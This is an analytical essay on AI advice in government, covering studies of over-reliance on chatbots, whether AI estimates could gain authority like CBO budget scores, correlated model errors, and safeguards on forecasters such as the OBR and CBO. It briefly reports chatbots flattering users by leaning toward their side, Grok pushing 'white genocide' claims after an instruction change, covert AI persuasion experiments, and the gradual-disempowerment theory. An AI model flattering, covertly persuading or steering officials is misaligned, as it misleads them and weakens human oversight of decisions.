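People seem more willing to take an AI's advice than to let it act for them. Park and colleagues showed 121 people in Britain and the United States eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with their children. Each person saw replies from three chatbots based on their answers to a values questionnaire. One recommended the option the person's values favoured, for reasons that matched those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite.

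Participants then considered new tasks and could choose one of the chatbots or none. They chose none 12% of the time when the chatbot would only give advice, but 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical and personal, but officials may choose similarly. A minister who would never let an AI approve a grant might still ask it which grants to approve and follow its answer.

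When participants chose which chatbot to ask about a dilemma, the most popular choice, at 40%, was the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of their preferred option. This suggests they didn't simply want to hear what they already thought. However, the researchers inferred people's preferred options from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with this chatbot's recommendation.

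*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models. It looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, some people asked Claude to judge whether their partner was manipulative, or had it write personal messages that they sent unchanged.

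Only about one conversation in 2,100 had the potential to severely distort users' value judgments, and about one in 6,000 had the potential to severely distort their actions. Milder cases were much more common. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential for distortion more favourably than others, but they gave lower ratings when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's judgment and regretted it.

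The researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, so these figures aren't override rates. Most of the users also weren't making decisions for a government. But the favourable ratings suggest that asking users whether they are satisfied is a poor way to detect over-reliance on an AI.

### What makes people overrule advice

A low override rate can result from how an office works as well as from what its staff believe. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish job centres, points out that earlier research focused more on people's mental limitations than on their working conditions.

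A heavy workload can make staff more reluctant to overrule a recommendation when they must justify doing so. One Polish job centre interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, so 60 interviews took about seven hours. If a counsellor needed 14 minutes to think through and write a justification for rejecting a recommendation, each rejection would take as long as two interviews. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police question scores less when they have more work.

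Making people justify only their rejections discourages them from dismissing good advice on a whim and gives designers a record of the tool's possible mistakes. It doesn't always produce deference. Kentucky's judges often departed from the default even though they had to give reasons, perhaps because the reasons could be so short. An organisation could instead require reasons for both accepting and rejecting advice, but busy staff might paste in the same sentence each time they accepted.

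Fear of blame can lead people to follow algorithmic advice or to overrule it. Niu argues that officials are safer from blame if they follow a system than if they overrule it, which fits cases where the advice is the cautious option. In Kentucky, the advice was usually to release the defendant. The public may blame a judge for releasing someone who then commits a serious crime, whatever the score was, but nobody will ever know if a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. This may help explain why the judges departed from the recommendations so often, although Stevenson's figures can't establish their motives.

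In Spain, Eticas found it unclear who was responsible for the final risk score, so officers may have felt safer leaving it alone.

People also need to find out when advice was wrong. Suppose an official receives 20 recommendations a week and 1% are wrong. She will receive about ten wrong ones in a year, and if only one in ten errors comes to light, she will learn of one. About a thousand others will have seemed fine, so she will have little reason to start checking. A more accurate AI would make this problem worse, because she would discover errors even less often.

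Access to other evidence can partly make up for this. The staff in Allegheny could compare the score with the family's records straight away, without waiting years to learn what happened to the child. An official who reads only an AI's summary of a thousand documents can't check the summary without opening the documents.

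## Could AI advice come to block proposals as budget scores do?

AI advice could come to block proposals as budget scores do, but only some of the necessary steps have happened. AI already produces advice faster than officials can check it, and some officials have stopped checking the output of simpler tools. However, no legislature is known to have budget rules that depend on an AI model's estimate.

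### Five premises

The argument that AI advice will acquire this power has five premises.

| Premise | Status in late 2026 | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice becomes cheaper than independent checking | Observed | Summaries and short-term forecasts |
| Officials stop checking it | Observed with simple scoring tools, plausible with language models | Polish job centres |
| Rules or customs begin to cite it | Observed with risk scores, no example with cost estimates | Kentucky's bail law |
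| Proposers write for it | Early signs | Politicians trying to change chatbots' answers |
| Nobody answers for its errors | Plausible | Unclear responsibility for risk scores in Spain |

An AI advisor would have de facto authority if its advice were easy to get and officials didn't check it. Rules and customs would make its advice more like a budget score, because they would constrain even people who distrusted it. Having nobody accountable for the advisor's errors would not increase its authority, but would make the errors harder to correct.

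Checking AI advice already takes much longer than producing it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and champion debaters discussed policy with members of the public. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words in under a second. An AI model made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about three hours.

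People in these conversations were also bad at noticing errors. Whether listeners thought a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the speaker's claims that were false. An official with reference books and colleagues might do better, but there are no good figures on how often officials overrule language models.

Kentucky's law shows that legislators will make an algorithm's output part of a decision, but the state's judges departed from most recommendations. To have the force of a budget score, an AI estimate would need a rule requiring extra votes, or a custom, such as members refusing to vote until they have seen it. It might gain such a rule or custom through an official body. If the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) built the platform two congressmen asked about, which would produce quick AI estimates, members might treat its figures as the CBO's own.

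House Republicans have used the "Byrd Bot" to write provisions that the Senate parliamentarian will accept. Their aim is still to satisfy the parliamentarian, but if they routinely dropped whatever the tool flagged, its output would in practice block proposals before the parliamentarian saw them. Some politicians already care what chatbots tell voters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a New York Times report from July that politicians were trying to change what chatbots say about them.

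When a CBO estimate turns out wrong, members of Congress can question the director in public, and either chamber can dismiss him. If an AI estimate were wrong, the official who used it could blame the tool, and the tool's supplier could reply that the official was responsible for checking the estimate.

### The abundance objection

A budget score can block a bill because Congress compares one official figure with a limit. AI could make it easy to get many different estimates. A sponsor who disliked one model's estimate could, in an afternoon, ask another model, reword the question, or change an assumption about how many people would claim a benefit. Opponents could do the same, and if everyone had a favourable estimate, no estimate would settle the argument.

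AI might weaken the existing scorekeepers without replacing them. In 2025 Senate Republicans needed only one alternative baseline to make extending their tax cuts look free. With AI, any legislator could produce a detailed alternative to a CBO estimate within minutes of its publication. Official advice is hard to override partly because there is no rival that others will accept, and AI could supply many rivals. Chatbots may also lean towards the user's side without being asked. A test by AlgorithmWatch produced different conclusions about AI regulation for two politicians' offices.

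This is a strong objection, but the CBO already has many rivals, and its figures count for more because the budget committees normally use them. A legislature could decide that only one AI tool's figures count, even if many others were available. But a majority could also replace that tool when its figures became inconvenient.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Looking for a favourable estimate works best when estimates differ, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one test, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when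 different companies had built them.

This limits how well one AI can check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it gave weaker models too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models also agreed when researchers asked them separately for trading advice.

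Under a standard formula, n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that ten copies of the same model are equivalent to only about 1.4.

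Correlated errors make it harder to find a favourable estimate, but they also make agreement among estimates less informative. The earlier example had a $100 billion bill and ten unbiased estimates, each with a typical error of $10 billion. The table shows what changes if the errors have the correlation that Spiro measured.

| | Independent estimates | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the ten, on average | $85 billion | $93 billion |
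| Typical error of the ten estimates' average | $3.2 billion | $8.9 billion |

A chair who picked the lowest AI estimate would understate the cost by about half as much as one who picked the lowest independent estimate. But a chair who averaged the AI estimates would gain little accuracy, and might take their closeness as proof that they were right. The example assumes that errors in cost estimates are as correlated as errors in yes-or-no forecasts, which is uncertain.

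Researchers also dispute how to interpret these correlations. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, questions that all the models got wrong appeared to be difficult, and the models no longer seemed alike. Nikhil Garg was also one of Kim's co-authors.

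Whether a legislature should replace its human analysts with AI depends partly on why models make the same mistakes. If models fail together only because a question is hard, human analysts will probably fail on it too, so the legislature would lose little by relying on AI. If models share errors that people don't make, replacing the analysts would remove a useful check.

Some models do provide a different opinion. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 113 forecasting questions from 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. Removing Grok 4 from the best combination of models lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points. The researchers, who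 work for the forecasting company Mantic, compared the models' forecasts rather than their errors, so some of the agreement may come from models being right.

There is no clear evidence yet that AI's shared errors have spread to skilled human forecasters. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open on Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch. People's forecasts moved towards the AI models' answers, but he found no statistically significant effect once he allowed for the forecasts' movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to copy the models than a busy official might have.

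All these studies gave the models the same questions. Politicians looking for a convenient answer would also change the question, so the studies can't show how much the politicians' estimates would differ. Two models might make the same mistake about how many people would claim a benefit, while each told its own user that the policy was a good idea.

### How one tool could become the default

Governments can make one model the default without declaring its advice official. When Microsoft offered British departments a free chatbot, for example, they had less reason to maintain their own. If a department bought one product for all its staff, the easiest second opinion would come from a colleague using the same tool.

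The same could happen in courts. Schneier and Sanders note that in 2024 a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, began using AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. Judges may have no duty to disclose such use. Schneier and Sanders accept that independent judges may choose their own tools, but they worry that one company's product could become dominant. The product's output on a disputed word could then influence many cases even if no court formally adopted it.

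Different products can also run on the same model. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) notes that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon have all built Anthropic's Claude into products that the US government uses. An official who compared answers from two of these products might be getting both answers from Claude.

Goodwin and Salem focus on a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which would have barred Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. The government planned to phase out Anthropic's products over six months but later allowed some federal use to continue. Goodwin and Salem argue that critical government functions now depend on a company that could disrupt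 them.

They also argue that this dependence moves policymaking into procurement. An agency usually has to publish a draft regulation and invite comments, but when it buys an AI system, officials and the supplier can decide how the system will work with much less public scrutiny. If the system screened grant applications, for example, its settings might affect who got money as much as the published criteria did.

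The Anthropic dispute is better evidence of dependence than of de facto authority through advice. The company tried to control how the government used its product, and the government had strong ways to retaliate. Goodwin and Salem also overstate the evidence when they say research consistently finds that people trust AI recommendations over human judgment. Experiments with Dutch civil servants, for example, found no such preference.

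Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute had equally good AI, the companies that built it could affect the outcome by deciding which positions their models would argue for. Legislators could therefore have many estimates and still depend on a few companies' choices.

### AI advisors compared with the CBO

The table compares the CBO with a typical AI advisor from a private supplier.

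| | CBO | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Belongs to Congress, whose leaders appoint the director | Belongs to a company with other customers |
| Mandate | Must estimate costs and may not recommend policies | Can answer most requests, including requests for recommendations |
| Published method | Publishes its baseline and explains its estimates | Supplier may keep its training and instructions secret |
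| Stability | Laws and agreements fix many conventions | Supplier may change the model or its instructions |
| Reach | Mainly budgets and the economy | Almost any subject |
| Private conversation | Advises privately on drafts but publishes formal estimates | Often advises only in private |
| Flattery | Gives everyone the same published figure | May adapt its answer to the user's views |

A change to an AI's instructions can affect all its users at once. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were out of place. They would be much less likely to notice if an update made a model assume that 5% more people would claim every new benefit.

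An AI advisor's wider range of tasks could make it either more or less powerful than the CBO. The same model might draft a bill, estimate its cost, predict legal challenges and summarise the public's response, so one mistaken assumption could affect all four. But the CBO's narrow role helps make its estimates influential, because Congress has built precise rules around them. Legislators would have no comparable rule for responding to an AI's general opinion of a bill.

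Private conversation also makes AI advice harder to challenge. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many believed an AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. An official who believed the same might accept an estimate that a few objections would have changed.

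An AI advisor could be fairer than the CBO in one respect. It could answer every member immediately, which would reduce the advantage that powerful committees get because the CBO's analysts give them priority.

### Whether AI could persuade officials

An AI advisor could also influence decisions by changing officials' minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Extensive coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

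The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can provide. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. When people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That decline would matter for an election several months away, but not for a minister who has to decide tomorrow.

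But people rarely have such conversations in everyday life. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers had some of the chatbots argue subtly against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

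Eight weeks of subtle argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader set of questions, the subtle argument had a statistically significant effect, but only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue for basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Participants also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

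Neither experiment tested officials. An official who asks an AI to assess a policy gives it an opening to argue, but more openings may not make it more persuasive. In Velez's experiment, people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often but showed no sign of changing their minds more. Officials may also know more about the issue and hear from people on the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

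*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world. This makes mass persuasion look like a less immediate danger, but it is weak evidence about advice that officials ask for, and de facto authority doesn't require persuasion.

### Losing control by small steps

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, presents a much broader theory, that people could lose control of whole institutions through small voluntary steps, without any AI seizing power. The paper argues that people control institutions partly through votes and spending, and partly because institutions need people to work in them. If AI did the work, an institution would have less reason to serve people's interests. Losing influence in one area could also weaken people's influence elsewhere, since economic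 power affects culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". He doubted that humans had ever been in control, and expected many people to own competing AI systems that would check each other. He thought the paper gave no real argument that enough AI systems would collude against people, since even American and Chinese systems seemed unlikely to cooperate much.

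Institutions could lose control without collusion, however. Each office might stop checking its AI's advice to save time, and offices using similar models might then make the same mistake. Competition would still help if somebody gained by exposing the mistake. For example, an opposition party might commission its own analysis of a failed policy. But it would have less reason to investigate a proposal that officials had quietly dropped.

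*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, so AI that shared their goals might make better decisions, and refusing to use it could be a serious mistake. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a decision-maker can gain by giving up control to a good advisor. The essay also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged. But people can respond only to problems they notice, and rejected proposals leave few visible results.

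*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An AI advisor could block proposals under much weaker assumptions. A committee could lose control over which bills it considers even if AI stopped improving and voters could still replace its members.

### From drafting aid to required estimate

Suppose a state legislature's budget committee receives 300 bills a year, but the fiscal office has time to estimate the cost of only 100. Staff start using an AI tool to draft bills, and the tool adds a rough cost estimate to each one. At first the committee's chair ignores these estimates and reads the bills to decide which to send to the fiscal office.

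The next year the chair is short of time and sends on only bills that the tool estimates will cost less than $5 million. **The tool gains de facto authority once this practice becomes routine.** If it changes its estimate for a bill from $4 million to $6 million, the bill usually dies. Yet no rule mentions the tool, and the chair is free to ignore it. The fiscal office will catch some estimates that are too low, but nobody checks the ones that are too high.

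Sponsors soon learn about the limit, run their drafts through the tool, and remove provisions until the figure falls just below $5 million. The tool now also has agenda-setting power, although it appears to block fewer bills.

The committee then adopts a rule that every bill must carry the tool's estimate, and that any bill estimated at more than $5 million needs a two-thirds vote to be considered. The rule formalizes authority that the tool already had, and a new chair can no longer abandon the practice alone.

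Later, the supplier updates the model, and its estimates rise by 10%. A bill that would have been estimated at $4.8 million is now estimated at $5.28 million. Because sponsors have been writing bills to fall just below the limit, the update could block many of them, even though no legislator has voted for a stricter limit.

A sponsor could challenge the tool with a lower cost estimate from another model, although similar models might give similar figures. Before the rule, this would work if the chair accepted the second estimate. After the rule, the sponsor would also need two-thirds of the committee to waive the limit, or a majority to change the rule.

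## Checks that have limited official forecasters

Some checks protect official forecasters from politicians who dislike their figures. For example, a British minister needs MPs' agreement to dismiss anyone on the OBR's governing committee. Other checks, such as yearly reviews of past forecasts, protect politicians and the public from a forecaster who may be wrong or too influential. The evidence of an effect is strongest for these reviews, which have led the OBR to change its models. There is much less evidence that vetoes over appointments have had an effect.

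### Narrow mandates

The forecasters may not recommend policies, and the OBR also may not analyse alternatives. These bans make it harder for ministers to accuse the forecasters of campaigning, and they leave policy choices to elected politicians.

Robert Chote told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that 42 of the world's roughly 55 fiscal councils, the official bodies that monitor public finances, make policy recommendations. Only two produce forecasts that bind their governments. The forecasts of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility aren't binding, so a chancellor can disagree with them and explain why.

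Both offices appear to keep to these limits. In *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, Hall-Strutt (2026) summarised the OBR's October forecast by calling the chancellor's headroom "small relative to risks around the forecast", but she did not suggest that he increase it. The OBR's mandate also rules out anything like the Dutch CPB's booklets of policy ideas.

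But a forecaster can influence what officials work on without recommending anything. In 2022 the OBR explained more openly how it would count a policy's effect on the economy's capacity. Richard Hughes, then its chair, told the committee that the government "overwhelmed" the office with initiatives, hoping to get credit for them. Before the OBR adopted its threshold of 0.1% of national output, it included 19 policies in its forecasts, only six of which met that threshold. Hughes thought officials could have better spent the effort on improving growth.

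Chote noticed a bias in what the Treasury submitted. It regularly sent him papers on the benefits of planned measures, but he didn't think that in ten years it had sent him one saying an earlier policy was working less well than expected.

The ban on analysing alternatives also has a drawback. MPs considering the benefit cuts of 2025 had an official estimate of the savings, but they couldn't ask the OBR how much another way of finding the money would raise. In the United States, the CBO works for both parties, so opponents of a bill can sometimes get an estimate of their own plan.

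### Appointment and dismissal

George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, gave the Treasury Committee its veto over appointments and dismissals so that nobody could doubt the office's independence. The 2011 Act also gives the OBR a right to the government information it reasonably needs. Chote said that foreign watchdogs that only review their government's forecasts can find it much harder to get information.

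An accident recently tested the appointment process. On 26 November 2025, people accessed the OBR's forecast online before Rachel Reeves presented her budget. The OBR traced the early release to a badly configured website. Westminster Brief's *OBR* quotes a minister telling Parliament that the OBR's own investigation called this the "worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR". Hughes took full personal responsibility and resigned on 1 December, the day the investigation came out.

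The Treasury took more than six months to nominate a successor, and didn't start recruiting until 20 February 2026. It chose Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England committee that sets interest rates. Angeloni reports in *Ex-MPC member Jonathan Haskel approved as OBR chair* that MPs questioned him on 15 July and approved him the next day. In the meantime, the other two members of the governing committee, David Miles and Tom Josephs, ran the office and produced the March forecast. The Treasury Committee warned that a future committee would be "well within its rights" to ignore any Treasury request for speed.

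MPs can reject a nominee, but they can't make the Treasury nominate anyone. A government that wanted a weaker OBR could leave the post empty, although there is no evidence that this was the reason for the delay in 2026. MPs' approval of Haskel doesn't show whether they would reject a chancellor's political ally. The veto may discourage chancellors from proposing one, but there would be no evidence of the nominations it prevented. The CBO's director has less protection, since either chamber of Congress can remove him.

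Hughes did not lose his job over a bad forecast either. In March 2024 the OBR underestimated the following year's borrowing by £65 billion, and nobody resigned. That seems reasonable, because much of the error came from later government decisions. A chair who expected to be dismissed for large errors might also copy other forecasters, since people are less likely to blame someone for a mistake that everyone made.

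The OBR still depends on the Treasury for money. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) recommends setting the OBR's budget separately from the Treasury's and adding members to the OBR's governing committee to oversee the main assumptions. Because of the website failure, the OBR also had to rely temporarily on the Treasury to publish its spring 2026 documents.

### Published methods

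If a forecaster publishes its methods, outsiders can look for mistakes and see how much a result depends on a disputed assumption. Publication can also deter manipulation. Chote wanted Treasury officials to know that if they tried anything "dodgy", even in a boring part of the public finances, the OBR would devote three pages to explaining it.

The CBO has recently become more open. libertylensecon, in *A Good Start*, counts 24 public collections of its computer code, up from six in the summer of 2025. They include models of tariffs, Social Security and state unemployment. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab used the CBO's code for taxes on capital to build their own model, which anyone can use to estimate the effects of a tax change.

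Outsiders still can't follow most estimates from start to finish. The newsletter points out that the CBO has published separate parts of its system without showing how they combine to produce a score. Congress's tax estimators, the Joint Committee on Taxation, are even less open. Because the CBO relies on their figures, much of many scores would remain unexplained even if the CBO were completely open.

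Outsiders can't use the US Freedom of Information Act to make the Congressional Budget Office release more, because the act doesn't cover Congress or the offices that work for it. Britain's equivalent does cover the Office for Budget Responsibility.

The *CBO Show Your Work Act* would require the CBO to publish the models, data and calculations behind its estimates. Representative Warren Davidson reintroduced the bill on 24 January 2025, and Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) lists no action since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill wouldn't cover the Joint Committee on Taxation, which libertylensecon wants to add.

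The CBO has a good reason for withholding some models. These models use tax and health records that the law keeps confidential, and someone who had a model and its published results might be able to work backwards to the records. The office told Congress that lawmakers could help by giving independent researchers their own legal access to more of the data. Preparing code for outsiders also takes analysts away from cost estimates, which are already backlogged.

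Representative Lloyd Smucker asked why the CBO doesn't label its estimates with high, moderate or low confidence, as intelligence agencies do. The CBO replied that for some major projections, such as the deficit, it has published ranges with a two-thirds chance of containing the actual result. For individual bills, it generally describes the main uncertainties in words, because producing ranges would delay the estimates and there is often too little data.

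Publishing code also reveals little of the confidential advice the CBO gives on draft bills. There is no clear example yet of outsiders using the CBO's published code to find an error that changed the fate of a bill.

### Review against outcomes

The OBR reviews its past forecasts every year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares borrowing in the financial year 2024-25, which came to £152 billion, with three earlier projections.

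| Date of projection | Projected borrowing | Error in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | £116 billion | £36 billion too low |
| March 2023 | £85 billion | £66 billion too low |
| March 2024 | £87 billion | £65 billion too low |

The oldest projection of borrowing, a scenario from the first months of the pandemic, was the closest. But it underestimated spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion. Inflation had raised both, so the errors mostly cancelled out. A review that looked only at borrowing would have missed these errors.

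The March 2024 forecast was almost exactly right about revenue but underestimated spending by £64 billion. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and a new government increased departments' budgets that autumn, which the OBR's rules didn't allow it to anticipate.

Through these reviews, the OBR found that it had underestimated how much the 2022 rise in energy prices would push up wages and other prices, so it changed some of its inflation equations. Energy prices rose sharply again in 2026, which will show whether the changes helped.

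A broader review in 2023 found that the OBR had been more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's earlier forecasts over the first three years of a forecast, but less accurate in years four and five. Hughes, like Ruth Curtice, blamed productivity forecasts and unrealistic spending plans. He said that in recent years departmental spending accounted for the whole error in borrowing forecasts for years four and five, after other errors cancelled out.

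Partly because of this finding, the OBR can now replace the government's plans for departmental spending with its own view of what the government's policies will cost. Chote was wary of the OBR predicting what future governments would spend, because he thought this would draw it into politics. Reviewing forecasts may therefore have made the OBR more accurate, but it also gave the OBR more discretion.

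However, the OBR evaluates its own work. Some economists argued that it had underestimated how much the spending increases of October 2024 would boost the economy. The OBR chose its own test, comparing its assumptions with growth in 2025, and concluded that they were unlikely to have been too low. It published its reasoning, so critics can dispute it.

The CBO publishes a similar review, which compares its June 2024 projections for the 2025 fiscal year with what happened, after adjusting the projections for laws Congress passed in between (CBO, 2026).

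| | Projected, $ billion | Actual, $ billion | Error | Average past error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,900 | 5,235 | 6% | 6% |
| Spending | 6,895 | 7,016 | 2% | 3% |
| Deficit | 1,996 | 1,782 | 0.7% of GDP | 1.1% of GDP |

The CBO did somewhat better than usual on the deficit, partly because it underestimated both revenue and spending. President Trump's tariffs caused over a third of the revenue error. The CBO doesn't try to predict such decisions, and without tariff revenue the error in the deficit falls from 0.7% of GDP to 0.3%. One good year is also weak evidence of how accurate the next will be. The CBO reported that it had underestimated 2024 spending by 6% and the 2024 deficit by 1.1% of GDP (CBO, 2025).

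These figures can't show whether the CBO scored a particular bill correctly. If the CBO underestimated a law's cost by $10 billion a year, the error would be about 0.14% of federal spending, too small to notice among larger errors. The CBO also adjusts for new laws using its own estimates of their costs.

The CBO Scoring Accountability Act, which Representative Andy Barr introduced in April 2025, would require follow-up reports on major laws. If a law's effects differed from the original estimate by more than 10%, the CBO would have to notify Congress and explain why. Congress Docket's *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025) shows no progress since its introduction. The bill will also lapse in January.

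NTUF's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO’s Estimates* supports the bill by citing electric vehicle tax credits. NTUF, the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, says the CBO expected the credits in a 2022 law to cost about $14 billion over a decade. Later estimates ranged from about $200 billion to $400 billion, partly because the Treasury's rules let leased vehicles qualify more easily. But Congress repealed the credits in 2025, so nobody will know what they would have cost over the full decade.

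Follow-up reports would also depend on other agencies keeping records, and the tax authorities kept only partial records for the 2022 enforcement funding. The reports would not cover bills that Congress dropped.

### Rival estimates

A second forecaster can reveal a mistake long before the results arrive. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, simulates the US population with more than 65 characteristics per household and calculates how a policy would affect taxes, spending and the economy. The group produced the $400 billion estimate for electric vehicle credits. It has promised to publish its models in substantial detail during 2026.

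Competing forecasts may also have influenced the OBR. For years it expected faster productivity growth than the Bank of England and some other forecasters. Hughes said its 2025 downgrade brought it back into line with them. He attributed the change to trade barriers and an ageing workforce, among other causes, so it isn't clear how much the competing forecasts mattered. Chote did say that official forecasters compare their productivity assumptions with other people's, but if that comparison contributed to the downgrade, it took years to do so.

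Competing figures can also make an official forecaster easier to ignore, as the Treasury's tax enforcement estimate did in 2021 and the Senate's alternative baseline did in 2025.

Penn Wharton advises politicians privately on draft policies, but if one of them says publicly that the group has scored a proposal, its rule is to publish the results so that others can check them. This makes it harder for politicians to misquote an estimate, but they can still ask about five versions and mention only the one that came out best.

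### Separating information from enforcement

Official estimates have more force when a rule depends on them, so governments can reduce a forecaster's power by publishing estimates without tying any rules to them.

In November 2025 Britain's Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) would assess whether the government was meeting its fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, while still publishing two forecasts. Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Debate* (2026) records a minister saying that the change followed International Monetary Fund advice and supported a promise to hold only one budget a year. If the change had applied in March 2025, Reeves would have received the same bad forecast but no formal assessment of whether she was meeting her rule.

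The chancellor might have cut benefits anyway. The OBR still forecasts the current budget each spring, so journalists and lenders can work out the headroom. The change also hasn't been tested under difficult conditions. The spring 2026 forecast left the chancellor no gap to close, and the later deterioration came in time for the autumn budget, when the formal assessment still applies.

In September 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would not affect the fiscal rules. Douglas Elmendorf supported the idea because many policies have important effects only after the fifth year. Miles and Josephs had warned in May that a ten-year horizon would be "less credible", according to City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change*.

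Chote pointed out that to make a ten-year forecast, the OBR would need to know the government's plans for taxes and benefits over the whole decade, and governments don't like to announce these. A chancellor considered ten-year forecasts while Chote was chair but decided against them. The OBR could make simple assumptions about the last five years, but Chote doubted that the result would be a good guide.

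Another risk is that politicians ignore forecasts that don't affect a rule. The OBR publishes 50-year projections, but Hughes said the government's response to them had shrunk from more than 100 pages to between 10 and 20, and that Parliament didn't debate them. Chancellors do rewrite whole budgets around the OBR's five-year forecast. The rules may explain the difference, but politicians may also care less about what happens in 50 years.

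In the United States, the proposed Preventive Health Savings Act would let the CBO estimate savings from preventive care over 30 years, but Congress couldn't use those estimates to enforce budget limits. Suppose a screening programme cost $10 billion and saved $4 billion in its first decade, then saved another $9 billion over the next two. Its official score would be a cost of $6 billion, even though it would save a net $3 billion over 30 years. Members could cite the long-term saving in debate but couldn't use it to pay for something else. The estimates might also disappoint supporters of prevention, because the CBO counts the taxes people pay and the benefits they receive if they live longer.

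### Comparing the evidence

The table ranks the six checks by the strength of the evidence that each changed a forecaster's work or influence. The order is a matter of judgment, especially in the lower half.

| Check | Best evidence of an effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review against outcomes | The OBR changed its inflation equations and can now question spending plans | Can't test estimates of bills that failed |
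| Separation from enforcement | Congress ignored CBO estimates of state and local costs, which no budget limit depended on | Politicians may ignore useful information |
| Rival estimates | House moderates accepted the Treasury's figure in 2021 | Politicians can pick the figure they prefer |
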